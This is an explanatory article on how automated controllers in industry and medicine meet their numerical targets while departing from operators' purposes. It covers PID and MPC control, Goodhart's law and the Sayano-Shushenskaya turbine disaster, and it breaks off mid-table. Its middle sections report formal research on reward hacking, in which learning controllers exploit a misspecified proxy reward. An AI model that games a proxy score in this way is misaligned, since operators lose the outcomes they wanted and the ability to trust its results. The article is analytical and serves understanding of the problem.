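# When automated control systems pursue a different goal from their operators, in industry and medicine

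## How an operator's purpose becomes a controller's target

An automatic controller measures a quantity in a machine or process, compares the reading with a target value, and adjusts a valve, heater or pump to correct any difference. Such controllers run power stations, refineries and chemical plants, as well as medical ventilators and insulin pumps. Process control developed as a discipline from about 1920, along with large continuous plants for ammonia and oil products. According to Skogestad's *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (2023), those plants at first had one operator at each valve, which soon became impractical. A modern control room operator mostly supervises. *Bio-inspired metaheuristic optimization for hierarchical architecture design of industrial control systems* (2026) describes an operator who monitors the automatic control and intervenes as the plant's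 regulations require.

An operator here is the person or organisation that a controller acts for and that can set or override it, such as a power company, a shift engineer, a doctor or a patient wearing a pump. Controllers work with numbers, so the operator's purpose has to be turned into a numerical target, and several people usually share that job. If they get it wrong, the result is goal divergence, in which a working controller meets its stated target but the outcome departs from what the operator wanted.

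### The feedback loop

For example, an operator might want a tank of water at 60 °C in a room at 20 °C. The water's temperature is the controlled variable, and 60 °C is the setpoint, the value the operator tells the controller to reach. In this example, each kilowatt of heating warms the water by 0.5 °C a minute, while heat loss cools it each minute by a tenth of the difference between its temperature and the room's. A simple controller applies 0.6 kilowatts for every degree of error, which is the setpoint minus the temperature reading.

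| Minute | Water (°C) | Error (°C) | Heater (kW) | Gain in the next minute (°C) | Loss in the next minute (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 24.0 | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 32.0 | 28.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 39.2 | 20.8 | 12.5 | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 43.5 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Much later | 50.0 | 10.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

This is a closed loop: measurements of the result determine the next action without a person in between. It also stops ten degrees short. At 50 °C the gain equals the loss, and nothing changes any more. Engineers in the 1920s met the same offset and at first corrected it by hand. Their lasting remedy, integral action, is a second term that grows for as long as an error lasts. If it grows by 0.05 kilowatts a minute for each degree of error, a ten-degree error adds half a kilowatt every minute, and the term settles only when the error is zero and it supplies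 the full 8 kilowatts that a tank at 60 °C needs. A third term responds to how fast the error changes. Together they make the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, the commonest kind in industry:

$$\text{action} = K_P \times (\text{error now}) + K_I \times (\text{error added up over time}) + K_D \times (\text{rate of change of the error})$$

The three $K$s are numbers that an engineer tunes. The formula includes the setpoint and the reading, but not the reason somebody wanted 60 °C.

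### From "make steam safely and cheaply" to a valve position

*Optimal Operation and Control of Heat-to-Power Cycles* (Zotica, Nord and colleagues, 2020) examines the control of a plant in which a boiler makes steam and a turbine uses it to generate electricity. The paper divides decisions by time scale: scheduling over weeks, site optimisation over days, unit optimisation over hours, supervisory control over minutes, and regulatory control over seconds. The company's purpose might be to make steam safely and cheaply.

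Managers first translate the operator's purpose into a production plan. According to *The Control and Optimization Hierarchy* in the textbook *Process Control*, they draw up this plan weekly, monthly or quarterly from market forecasts, the supply of raw materials and past operating costs. The plan specifies how much steam or power the plant should produce, but no longer includes what the customer needed the steam for.

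An optimiser, where a plant has one, then looks for the cheapest way to deliver that amount. It needs an objective function, a formula that scores outcomes and that the program maximises or minimises. For the steam plant, Zotica and colleagues minimise

$$J = -(p_W W + p_S S - p_F F - p_U U)$$

where $W$ is power, $S$ steam sold, $F$ fuel, $U$ utilities such as cooling water, and each $p$ a price. The formula omits capital, staff and maintenance, because the analysis concerns a plant that already exists. That is reasonable for capital. Maintenance is less clear-cut, since the way a company runs a boiler affects how soon it wears out.

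$J$ now represents "cheaply", and "safely" is represented by constraints, which are limits that the controller may not cross at all (hard) or may cross for a stated penalty (soft). In this plant, steam pressure must stay below 220 bar to spare the metal and extend its life, and the flue gas must leave at 150 °C or more to prevent corrosion. The pressure limit accounts for wear only coarsely, because a boiler at 219 bar and a boiler at 150 bar both satisfy it, and $J$ adds no penalty for the extra strain on the first.

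Most plants have no automatic optimiser. Skogestad notes that people then do the economic optimisation by hand, if anyone does it, or engineers build some of it into the control layer. Lecture slides from NTNU, the Norwegian university where he works, place a manager at the top of the hierarchy, a process engineer below, and then an operator who either shares the next two levels with software or fills them alone. The loss here comes from habit, and a setpoint can stay in use for years after the reason for it has gone. Zotica and colleagues observe that operators often keep to established practice because the plant has always run that way, while feed, prices and equipment change.

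This layer passes down setpoints, and a setpoint seldom equals the limit behind it. Skogestad's slides *Plantwide process control* call this gap the back-off. For a hard constraint, it has to cover the measurement bias plus the largest swing that control allows. With a bias of 2 bar and swings of 5 bar, a limit of 220 bar gives a setpoint of 213 bar. Better control permits a smaller back-off and more production. The engineer who narrows the back-off knows why it was 7 bar, but the next shift sees only the setpoint.

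Someone must also decide which quantity to give a setpoint. Skogestad's example is a marathon runner who wants the shortest possible time. Speed is a poor choice because the best speed is the highest the runner can sustain, and any setpoint above that is unreachable. If the setpoint is too low, say 12 km/h for someone capable of 14, the runner meets the target at every kilometre but finishes half an hour later than necessary. Heart rate works better because its best value stays nearly the same when conditions change. Like almost everything that controllers hold steady, heart rate is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the outcome the operator cares about.

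To hold several setpoints at once, large refineries and petrochemical plants often use model predictive control (MPC). The controller runs a model of the plant forward, compares possible sequences of moves, carries out the first move of the best one, and starts again from fresh measurements. A typical score, again one to minimise, is

$$J_c = \sum_{k=0}^{N} (y_k - y_{s,k})^T Q\,(y_k - y_{s,k}) + \Delta u_k^T R\,\Delta u_k$$

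with $y_k$ the predicted values $k$ steps ahead, $y_{s,k}$ their setpoints and $\Delta u_k$ the change in valve positions. An engineer chooses the weights $Q$ and $R$, which settle how much a missed setpoint counts against an abrupt move. The prices that filled $J$ are gone. If fuel doubles in cost at noon, $J_c$ stays as it was until somebody, or some program, sends down new setpoints.

PID controllers at the lowest level turn setpoints into valve positions within seconds. In Zotica and colleagues' design, the feedwater pump maintains the water level in the boiler drum, a spray of cool water keeps the steam from overheating, and the cooling water maintains the pressure in the condenser. Each loop takes one reading and adjusts one device, so none measures the state of the whole plant. *Computers and the Conservation of Energy* (2010) warns that running every boiler and turbine at its own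 best efficiency does not guarantee the best result for the plant, and may even worsen it.

In the steam plant, each device's role also depends on the mode, a state of the controller that determines which target it pursues and how. In boiler-driven mode, the fuel feed controls power and the steam valve controls pressure. Turbine-driven mode reverses these roles, which makes power respond faster. In floating-pressure mode, the steam valve stays open and the fuel feed controls power while pressure drifts. When pressure reaches a limit, the fuel feed switches to controlling pressure, and the controller stops pursuing its power target.

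Zotica and colleagues judge floating pressure the most efficient, because an open valve wastes the least energy, but report that operators in practice prefer to control the pressure. This may be partly habit, but operators may also want the faster changes of output and the more predictable plant that constant pressure allows. The formula $J$ has no term for either benefit.

### Reinforcement learning

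In every layer described so far, an engineer wrote the controller's rule or its model. Machine learning can produce either one from data, as *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023) describes. Reinforcement learning (RL) relies on learning the most. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulation, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect as much reward as possible. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) calls the reward function the RL agent's "only specification of the goal".

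The Industrial Benchmark is a simulated machine whose standard reward is minus the sum of energy consumption and mechanical wear. That reward encourages inaction, since a machine that does little uses little energy and hardly wears. Researchers using the benchmark therefore added a penalty for missing the output setpoint, with a weight of 1.0, compared with 0.005 each for energy consumption and wear. Unlike a PID controller, which has the setpoint built into its formula, a learning controller takes the setpoint into account only as far as the designer includes it in the reward.

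### Protective trips and alarm limits

The protective trip, an automatic disconnection or shutdown when a measured value crosses a limit, is separate from all these layers. The safety report of the Peach Bottom nuclear station in Pennsylvania, the *PBAPS UFSAR* (2019) on file with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists feedwater, pressure and turbine control as power generation systems and lists the reactor protection system separately, under safety functions. Different people also choose the trip's values. In an example from the NRC, if the safety analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch (about 91 bar), that figure becomes a limit in the plant's technical specifications, which the NRC approves and attaches to the operating licence. US regulations (eCFR) require a trip setting at which automatic action corrects the abnormal situation before the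 plant exceeds the safety limit.

A protective system of this sort may sit idle for a long time. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, has a category for those that act no more than once a year. A reactor trip limits the release of radioactive material by limiting fuel damage and pressure. Its purpose does not include maintaining supply to the customers who lose power when the reactor shuts down.

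Medicine has the same chain from purpose to target, with fewer links. A clinician wants a patient with diabetes to stay healthy for decades and to get safely through the night. The insulin pump receives a glucose setpoint or a target range, such as 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre. The clinician and patient choose this target within the limits of the device, but the manufacturer's engineers have already chosen the dosing rule and its limits. The pump then takes a sensor reading every few minutes and adjusts the insulin. On a ventilator, the clinician sets a volume or a pressure for each breath and, on some machines, a target range for oxygen in the blood. Alarm limits partly serve the purpose of a trip, but an alarm calls a person while the machine normally keeps running, because switching off a ventilator is unsafe for a patient who depends on it. Glucose and blood oxygen are also proxies,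 and a device can hold either in range without making the patient better.

### What counts as goal divergence

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, and takes that function from the component's written requirements. A part that satisfies its requirements has not failed, even if they include behaviour that harms the larger system. Leveson's example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed although its legs and software both worked. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced spurious signals, which was normal for them. The software treated the signals as touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines too early.

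A failure counts as goal divergence only if it meets four conditions. The sensors, software and moving parts must all have worked as specified. The operator must have deliberately set or accepted the target. The controller must have met that target, and the result must still have differed from what the operator wanted. A hypothetical hospital can illustrate these conditions. It sets its hot-water tank to 60 °C to keep bacteria out of the taps.

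| Case | What happens | Why it is or is not goal divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | The thermometer drifts and reads 60 °C when the water is at 48 °C | The water is not at the setpoint |
| Software fault | After a restart, a bug freezes the heater at its last power level | The controller no longer follows its own rule |
| Sabotage | An intruder lowers the setpoint to 40 °C and hides the change | The target is the intruder's |
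| Operator error | A technician means to type 60 and types 50 | Nobody chose the target |
| Goal divergence | The tank stays at 60 °C, but water cools in a long pipe and bacteria grow at the last tap | Everything works, and the hospital wanted safe taps |

Now suppose the thermometer is accurate but sits beside the heating element. It correctly reads 60 °C while the bottom of the tank stays at 45 °C. Whether this is a malfunction depends on the drawings. If they showed the sensor at the bottom and the fitter put it elsewhere, the installation is faulty. If they showed it beside the heater, every part worked as specified and the case is goal divergence. The distinction is awkward because the tank is physically identical in both cases, and sometimes no drawing settles the question.

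Real incidents can mix the categories. The chapter *Control* in Trevor Kletz's casebook of plant accidents, *What Went Wrong?*, describes a water supply that a plant also relied on for firefighting. A low-pressure alarm was supposed to show when the supply was unavailable. Someone closed off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the line kept its pressure, so the alarm stayed silent. Closing the valve was operator error. The alarm was working as specified, but it detected low pressure, and pressure had stopped being a good proxy for available water.

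The definition also relies on knowing what the operator wanted. After an accident, everyone will say they wanted to avoid it, so plans, permits and instructions written beforehand are better evidence than recollection.

No industry-wide count exists of cases in which a controller's goal differed from its operator's. The closest is an analysis of 34 control-system incidents in HSE's *Out of control* (2003), unchanged from the 1995 edition. According to a trade-press summary, FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of the incidents (15 of them), compared with 20% for changes after commissioning and 15% for operation and maintenance. Inadequate specification can also mean a missing technical detail, not just a badly chosen goal, and the sample is small and old. The figures still suggest that a controller's written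 instructions need checking at least as carefully as its parts.

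## Formal analysis: when meeting the target makes the outcome worse

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), warned that a machine will pursue the purpose people put into it even when they wanted something else. In one example, a bottle factory runs for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to conduct a push-button war by practising on a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country does not survive.

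Wiener also worried that a fast machine could finish its task before anyone understood how it was doing it. The power to switch a machine off is of little use to an operator who doesn't know that something is wrong. He compared this to ataxia, in which a patient has sound muscles but falls over because the body sends no signal about where the limbs are. The factory owner could have stopped the machines on any day, but he needed sales figures to know that he should.

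Economics has a related idea about measurements. Goodhart's law, in its popular wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure". Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, trace it to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on monetary management in the UK. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the mechanism by splitting a faulty score into two parts:

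$$\text{score} = \alpha \times (\text{what matters}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{something else that raises the score})$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. While nobody acts on the score, the two parts may well rise and fall together. Once a controller selects actions for their high scores, it will favour anything that raises either part, and the part that doesn't matter may be easier to raise.

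### Five kinds of divergence

A controller may hold the wrong variable, such as the temperature of the hospital's tank when the purpose is safe water at the taps.

A target may also omit a consideration, as the steam plant's cost formula omits maintenance. Omissions are sometimes harmless, as Skalse and colleagues show with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the robot's score counts only the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never means a worse result for the owner. If it counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. By their rule of thumb, an omission is harmless if everything left out is, taken together, less important than any single item that remains, so a target that omits safety would fail the test in any plant.

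Skalse and colleagues also cite a 2020 proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that optimising a score that omits some of what matters can make the true outcome arbitrarily bad. The proof assumes that each further gain in one good is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of the others. Both assumptions seem plausible for a plant near its limits, where each extra megawatt causes more wear than the one before.

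In other cases the target includes everything relevant but has the wrong weights or limits. If the weights in an MPC controller penalise abrupt valve moves too lightly, the controller can hold every setpoint well but wear out the valves.

A target can also be right when somebody chooses it and wrong later, like the setpoints that operators keep out of habit.

Finally, several controllers can each meet their own target and together produce a result that nobody wanted. Suppose two boilers each run most efficiently at 80 tonnes of steam an hour, and their controllers hold them there. If the plant needs only 120 tonnes an hour, it wastes 40 tonnes an hour even though both controllers meet their targets.

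Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty rewards for learning controllers into three categories. In a misweighting, the reward includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, the reward uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average vehicle speed in place of commuting time. In a scope error, the reward measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a period, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

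| Kind of divergence | Nearest category in Pan and colleagues | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | Ontological | Well |
| Omitted consideration | Ontological | Loosely, since a missing cost is also a cost with a weight of zero |
| Wrong weights or limits | Misweighting | Well for weights; no category covers limits |
| Target that suited earlier conditions | Scope (period) | Partly, since old prices are also wrong weights |
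| Several controllers | Scope (area) | Partly, since the categories leave out the effect of one controller on another |

In simulations, five of the nine faulty rewards that Pan and colleagues built led to a policy with low true reward. These were one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. Nine hand-made cases are far too few to estimate a rate, but a small worked example shows why a wrong weight might do less harm than a missing term.

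### Reward hacking and the output-and-wear example

Reward hacking is the usual name for goal divergence in a learning controller. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, point out two difficulties in defining it. First, the definition should exclude a reward that is the opposite of the true one, because such a reward leads to terrible results but was never a reasonable proxy. Second, the definition needs a threshold for how bad the result must be, because a mediocre result is hardly hacking. They solve both by comparing the controller with an existing way of running the system, which they call the base policy and others call the reference policy.

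Suppose a machine's output $P$ can be as high as 120. The machine's true value to the operator is output minus wear. Wear is zero up to an output of 90 and $0.1(P-90)^2$ above that. Human operators have always run the machine at outputs spread evenly between 60 and 90. The company now installs a controller that maximises $P$.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | The condition of the system, and what the controller does | One unchanging state; the action is the output $P$ |
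| Policy, $\pi$ | A rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | Any way of choosing $P$ |
| True reward, $R$ | A score for what the operator cares about | $P$ minus wear |
| Proxy reward, $\tilde R$ | The score that the controller maximises | $P$ |
| Reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | An existing way of running the system | The operators' habit |
| Occupancy measure, $\mu$ | The share of time a policy spends on each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less | Equal shares from 60 to 90, nothing above |
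| Return, $J(\pi, R)$ | The average reward, using those shares | 75 for the operators, on both rewards |
| Standard deviation, $\sigma$ | The typical distance of a reward from its average | About 8.7 for the operators, on both rewards |

Laidlaw and colleagues call $\tilde R$ a correlated proxy if

$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \times \frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] > 0$$

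For each situation that arises under the reference policy, the formula takes the number of standard deviations the proxy and the true reward each lie above or below their averages, and multiplies the two numbers. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average of these products. The result, $r$, is 1 when the two rewards have a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

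$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

The proxy counts as hackable if a policy optimal for it has this result. In the example, output and value are identical everywhere the operators have run the machine, so $r$ is exactly 1 and no data from their logbooks would reveal a flaw in the proxy.

| Output $P$ | Wear | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0 | 75 |
| 90 | 0 | 90 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 92.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 |
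| 110 | 40 | 70 |
| 120 | 90 | 30 |

The controller goes to 120 and delivers a value of 30, well below the operators' average of 75. The true optimum is 95, where one more unit of output causes exactly one more unit of wear. A cautious trial at 95 would have made the proxy look even better, because value rises with output up to that point.

The example also suggests why a controller can do well even when its score has the wrong weights. If the score includes wear at half its true cost, the controller chooses an output of 100, where the value is 90, only 2.5 below the best possible. It still does better than the operators as long as its score includes at least about 27% of the true cost of wear. At a tenth of the true cost, it raises output to 120 again. Limits on output work in a similar way. A controller that maximises output alone reaches the optimum under a hard limit of 95 and still does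 better than the operators under a limit of 108, but under a limit of 115 the value drops to 52.5.

An output of 100 is goal divergence without reward hacking, since it misses the best result but improves on existing practice. The distinction seems sensible, but it means that whether a result counts as reward hacking depends on how good the existing practice was. The definition also takes the true reward as given, and people can disagree about what that is. In simulations of insulin dosing, Pan and colleagues treat health risk as the proxy and cost to a less well-off patient as the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator, but with health as the true reward and a proxy that favours saving money on insulin.

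### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much true reward a policy gains over the reference policy:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The new symbol, $\chi^2$, measures how differently the two policies divide their time among states and actions, and it is zero when they divide it identically. Suppose a proxy has $r = 0.8$ and a policy gains one standard deviation on it. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true gain is at least half a standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the formula allows a true loss of up to a quarter of a standard deviation. A gain on the proxy is therefore weaker evidence of a true gain the further the controller has moved from familiar operation. Laidlaw and colleagues base a training method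 on this.

The theorem covers only policies that never do anything the reference policy never does. It gives the right answer for outputs between 60 and 90, since running steadily at 90 gains 15 on the proxy and 15 in true value. The operators never ran the machine at 120, so the theorem does not apply there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) shows that outside the range the reference policy covers, the correlation puts no limit on how bad the true reward can be. However, a controller that stays inside the familiar range never finds the better output of 95.

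Skalse and colleagues set a much stricter standard. They call a proxy hackable if some policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward. Their main theorem applies to any set containing a policy whose action probabilities can change slightly in any direction without taking it out of the set, such as the set of all policies that may choose actions at random. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives all policies the same score.

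Randomness makes the standard so demanding, as the machine shows. If the machine has a hard limit of 95, more output always means more value, so output and value rank all steady settings in the same order. But running at 95 for 90% of the time and at 60 for the rest gives a higher average output than running steadily at 90 (91.5 against 90) and a lower average value (89.25 against 90). Output is therefore a hackable proxy for value, even though a controller that maximises it under this limit will settle on the true optimum.

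This is a reason not to use the theorem to predict what controllers will do. Skalse and colleagues say that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the correlated-proxy definition less strict because it considers only reasonable proxies and compares the result with a reference policy. However, the theorem still applies even when only policies close to the best proxy score, or only policies almost free of randomness, are considered, because both sets also have volume.

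Skalse and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for a finite list of policies. For any true reward, there is at least one unhackable proxy that neither copies its ranking nor scores every policy the same. They find one by gradually changing the true reward until two policies it ranked differently are tied, just before their order would reverse. A proxy that ties two policies does not put them in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in this theorem. The proof also requires that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state, do not lie on a single line. If they do, every reward ranks the policies in one of two opposite orders, so two rewards that rank them differently must conflict.

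A plant with a short list of approved operating recipes resembles this case. But the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, and the one the engineer chooses may not be safe. If the approved recipes produce outputs of 90, 95 and 100 and the proxy is output, the recipe that produces 100 ranks first even though its true value is lower than that of the recipe that produces 95.

All these results by Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions and a reward that depends only on the present state and action. A real plant fits the first assumption only approximately, because temperatures and pressures vary continuously. The second is harder to satisfy when the reward depends on wear, because metal fatigue builds up over years and the model has to include the accumulated damage in its description of the present state.

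MPC raises a further problem, because its model of the plant can be wrong as well as its score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a parallel result for models: on any set of policies with volume, an imperfect model will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, unless it ranks all of them correctly or scores them all the same. Here even a finite list of policies brings no general guarantee. Planning less far ahead does limit the damage. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next, then no misranking exceeds $\varepsilon$ on both the model's score and the real one as long as the planning horizon is at most

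$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 1$, equal to the maximum reward for a single step, the horizon can be at most 11 steps if the error is 1% and 6 steps if it is 4%. This is the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, where each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. The figures also assume finitely many states, so an engineer could use them to estimate how quickly errors accumulate, but not to choose settings for a refinery.

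### Simple feedback loops

Most of this reasoning concerns controllers that search for a high score. A PID controller doesn't search, so one could object that it optimises too weakly for the reasoning to apply. Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the range of policies a controller can effectively search, which depends on the size of its model, how long it is trained, and the actions and observations available to it. By that measure, a tuned PID loop has almost no optimisation power, because its formula is a single policy.

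The objection largely holds for omitted considerations and wrong weights. With a setpoint of 85, the loop keeps the machine at 85 and does not drive it to 120, and it has no weights to get wrong. The protection is incomplete because integral action keeps adjusting the output until the error is gone, regardless of other effects. If scale builds up on a heating element, the loop will run the heater harder to keep the water at 60 °C, with no allowance for fuel or wear.

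Controlling the wrong variable can cause harm through feedback alone, without any search. Suppose again that the hospital's thermometer sits beside the heating element, and that its reading is the average of the water's temperature and the heater's. With the heater at 75 °C, the reading settles at 60 when the water is at 45. On a colder night the heater has to run at 80, and the water drops to 40 while the reading stays at 60. Before anyone connected the thermometer to the heater control, a higher reading usually meant warmer water. Now the control keeps the reading nearly constant, so it no longer shows whether the water is warm enough.

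The objection also fails when a setpoint is out of date. If the machine ages until wear begins at an output of 80 instead of 90, a loop that still holds the old optimum of 95 delivers a value of 72.5, less than the 73.9 that the operators would get from their former habit of running between 60 and 90. The objection fails too for a limit in the wrong place and for the two boilers, which waste 40 tonnes of steam an hour under the simplest possible loops.

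Even where the objection holds for the loop, the people who supervise it may be doing the searching. Skalse and colleagues count as optimisation any search process that tends to move towards policies with a higher proxy reward, and a manager who raises a setpoint whenever the last increase improved results is doing this. Suppose the manager starts at an output of 90 and adds 5 a month. After six increases the machine is running at 120, and the production figures have improved every month. The resulting wear becomes visible only when a technician opens the casing at the annual overhaul.

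## Accident investigation: the power-output target at Sayano-Shushenskaya, 2009

At 8:13 on the morning of 17 August 2009, one of the ten turbines at the Sayano-Shushenskaya hydroelectric station in southern Siberia broke out of its mounting. Water from behind the dam flooded the turbine hall, and 75 people died. An automatic controller had been raising and lowering the turbine's output all night to match what the Siberian grid needed, and it was still doing so when the turbine failed. The accident is therefore a test of whether a power-output target can contribute to a disaster even when the controller works as designed.

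Rostekhnadzor, Russia's industrial safety regulator, published its findings on 3 October 2009. It withdrew the report a few months later, according to Hamill's *Sayano Shushenskaya 2009 Accident Update*. Much of the report's content survives in summaries and in articles by engineers who used its data, though these accounts disagree on some details.

### Four operating zones

The station had Francis turbines, each able to produce 640 megawatts (MW). In a Francis turbine, adjustable vanes called wicket gates let water onto a wheel, and a draft tube below carries the water away. At certain outputs, the water leaves the wheel as a rotating vortex, causing pressure pulses that shake the whole machine. These outputs depend on the head, the difference in height between the water above the dam and the water below it. The head was 212 m on the day of the accident.

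| Zone | Output of one unit (MW) | Status | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–265 | Allowed | Acceptable vibration, low efficiency |
| II | 265–570 | Not recommended | Strong vibration and blows from the water |
| III | 570–640 | Recommended | Highest efficiency |
| IV | Above 640 | Forbidden | No operation allowed |

The output figures come from the official report, as reported in a 2010 Water Power Magazine article by hydropower engineer Frank Hamill. *Analytical-numerical analysis of closed-form dynamic model of Sayano-Shushenskaya hydropower plant* (Kuznetsov, Yuldashev and Yuldashev, 2021) traces the zones to full-scale tests in the late 1980s, so engineers had known about the rough range for about twenty years before the accident.

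It is less clear how strictly "not recommended" was meant. *Научные аспекты техногенной аварии и восстановления Саяно-Шушенской ГЭС* (2021), by Fedorov and Petrenya, two members of the official commissions, calls zone II a transitional range that is unsuitable for prolonged operation. On that reading, a unit may pass through the zone but should not stay there. In Engineering New Zealand's *Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydropower Plant Disaster* (2022), the turbine specialist Don Erpenbeck compares even passing through it to an earthquake and says operators should do so quickly and seldom. He also considers running for long periods in zone I hard on a turbine.

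Zone III is only 70 MW wide. Nine units running in it can change the station's total output by no more than 630 MW.

### Group power control

Four aluminium smelters accounted for about 70% of demand on the grid, and their consumption could change abruptly. When consumption exceeds generation, generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. According to Water Power Magazine, the industry's managers wanted steadier frequency in Siberia from 2002 and ordered automatic load control at stations where staff had previously set each unit's load by hand. At Sayano-Shushenskaya, the new system entered commercial operation in the first half of 2009.

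Kazantsev (2021) explains in *Исследование и разработка алгоритмов группового регулирования активной и реактивной мощности ГЭС* that a group power controller lets the grid's control centre treat a whole station as one generator. The centre sends the station a target for total power, and the controller subtracts the output of any units running on individual settings and divides the rest among the others. The controlled variable is the station's total power, and the setpoint is whatever the grid needs at that moment.

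The rule for dividing the total matters a lot when each unit has a rough zone. Suppose six units are each running at 605 MW and the required total falls by 100 MW. If one unit has priority and takes the whole reduction, it drops to 505 MW, well inside zone II. If the six share the reduction equally, each drops to about 588 MW and stays in zone III.

Sharing a load reduction equally among the units is sometimes harder on them. A reduction of 300 MW would put all six units at 555 MW, inside the rough zone (zone II). Lowering one unit to 265 MW and raising the other five to 613 MW would be gentler, because only one unit would cross the zone. To find that solution, a controller's rule must include the zone limits and favor staying out of zone II. On the night of the accident, the controller gave priority to Unit 2, which made the largest load swings.

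### The night of 16 August

At 8:31 p.m. a fire at the Bratsk hydroelectric station cut its communication lines to the grid's control centre. Bratsk normally provided 80% of the region's regulation and Sayano-Shushenskaya 20%, according to a Japanese summary of the official findings, JEPIC's *ロシア：サヤノ・シュシェンスコエ水力における爆発事故の調査結果を発表* (2009). The dispatcher assigned all of it to Sayano-Shushenskaya. Staff there switched the group controller to regulating mode, in which most units followed commands from the control centre.

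At 11:14 p.m. the dispatchers decided to start Unit 2, which had been in reserve. According to Power Magazine's *Investigating the Sayano-Shushenskaya Hydro Power Plant Disaster*, they considered it the most reliable unit because it had recently been serviced. That servicing, from January to March, was partly meant to fix the unit's vibration but had not done so. Staff had taken the unit out of service again in early August because of the vibration, so the date of its last repair was a poor guide to its condition.

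Six units were now regulating (1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9), three ran at steady output (3, 8 and 10), and Unit 6 was down for maintenance. Overnight the station's total output varied between 2,800 and 4,415 MW. Unit 2 changed load 12 times between midnight and 2:30 a.m. Fedorov and Petrenya count five complete passages through the rough zone (zone II) after 11:14 p.m.; the turbine broke loose during the sixth. Unit 2 was producing 605 MW at 8:00 a.m. and 475 MW, in the middle of the rough zone, at 8:13, and its output fell to zero 25 seconds later.

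Vibration at the turbine's bearing had grown fourfold since late April. It reached 840 micrometres at the time of the failure, against a permitted maximum of 160. No other unit had exceeded 200 over those months. Unit 2 had a working vibration monitor, installed that year, but nobody had formally accepted it for continuous use, so staff were not allowed to rely on its data. Engineering New Zealand gives a different account, in which operators switched off vibration alarms that kept sounding. High vibration did not stop the turbine automatically in either account.

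According to Power Magazine, the logs show that the controller had set Unit 2's output in the not-recommended zone to meet the grid's demand, and that staff did not object. People who supervise automation often don't intervene, and the staff had no approved vibration reading to justify doing so. But they did have the power reading, and 475 MW was plainly in zone II.

### Why the swings forced units through the rough zone

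One could blame the crossings on a badly designed controller, but some of them follow from the target itself. Assume, as a simplification, that all nine available units are free to move and that none may settle in zone II. If $k$ units are in zone III and the remaining $9-k$ are in zone I, the station's total output $P$ must satisfy

$$570k \ \le\ P \ \le\ 640k + 265(9-k)$$

| Units in zone III | Lowest total (MW) | Highest total (MW) |
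|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,280 | 3,885 |
| 5 | 2,850 | 4,260 |
| 6 | 3,420 | 4,635 |
| 7 | 3,990 | 5,010 |

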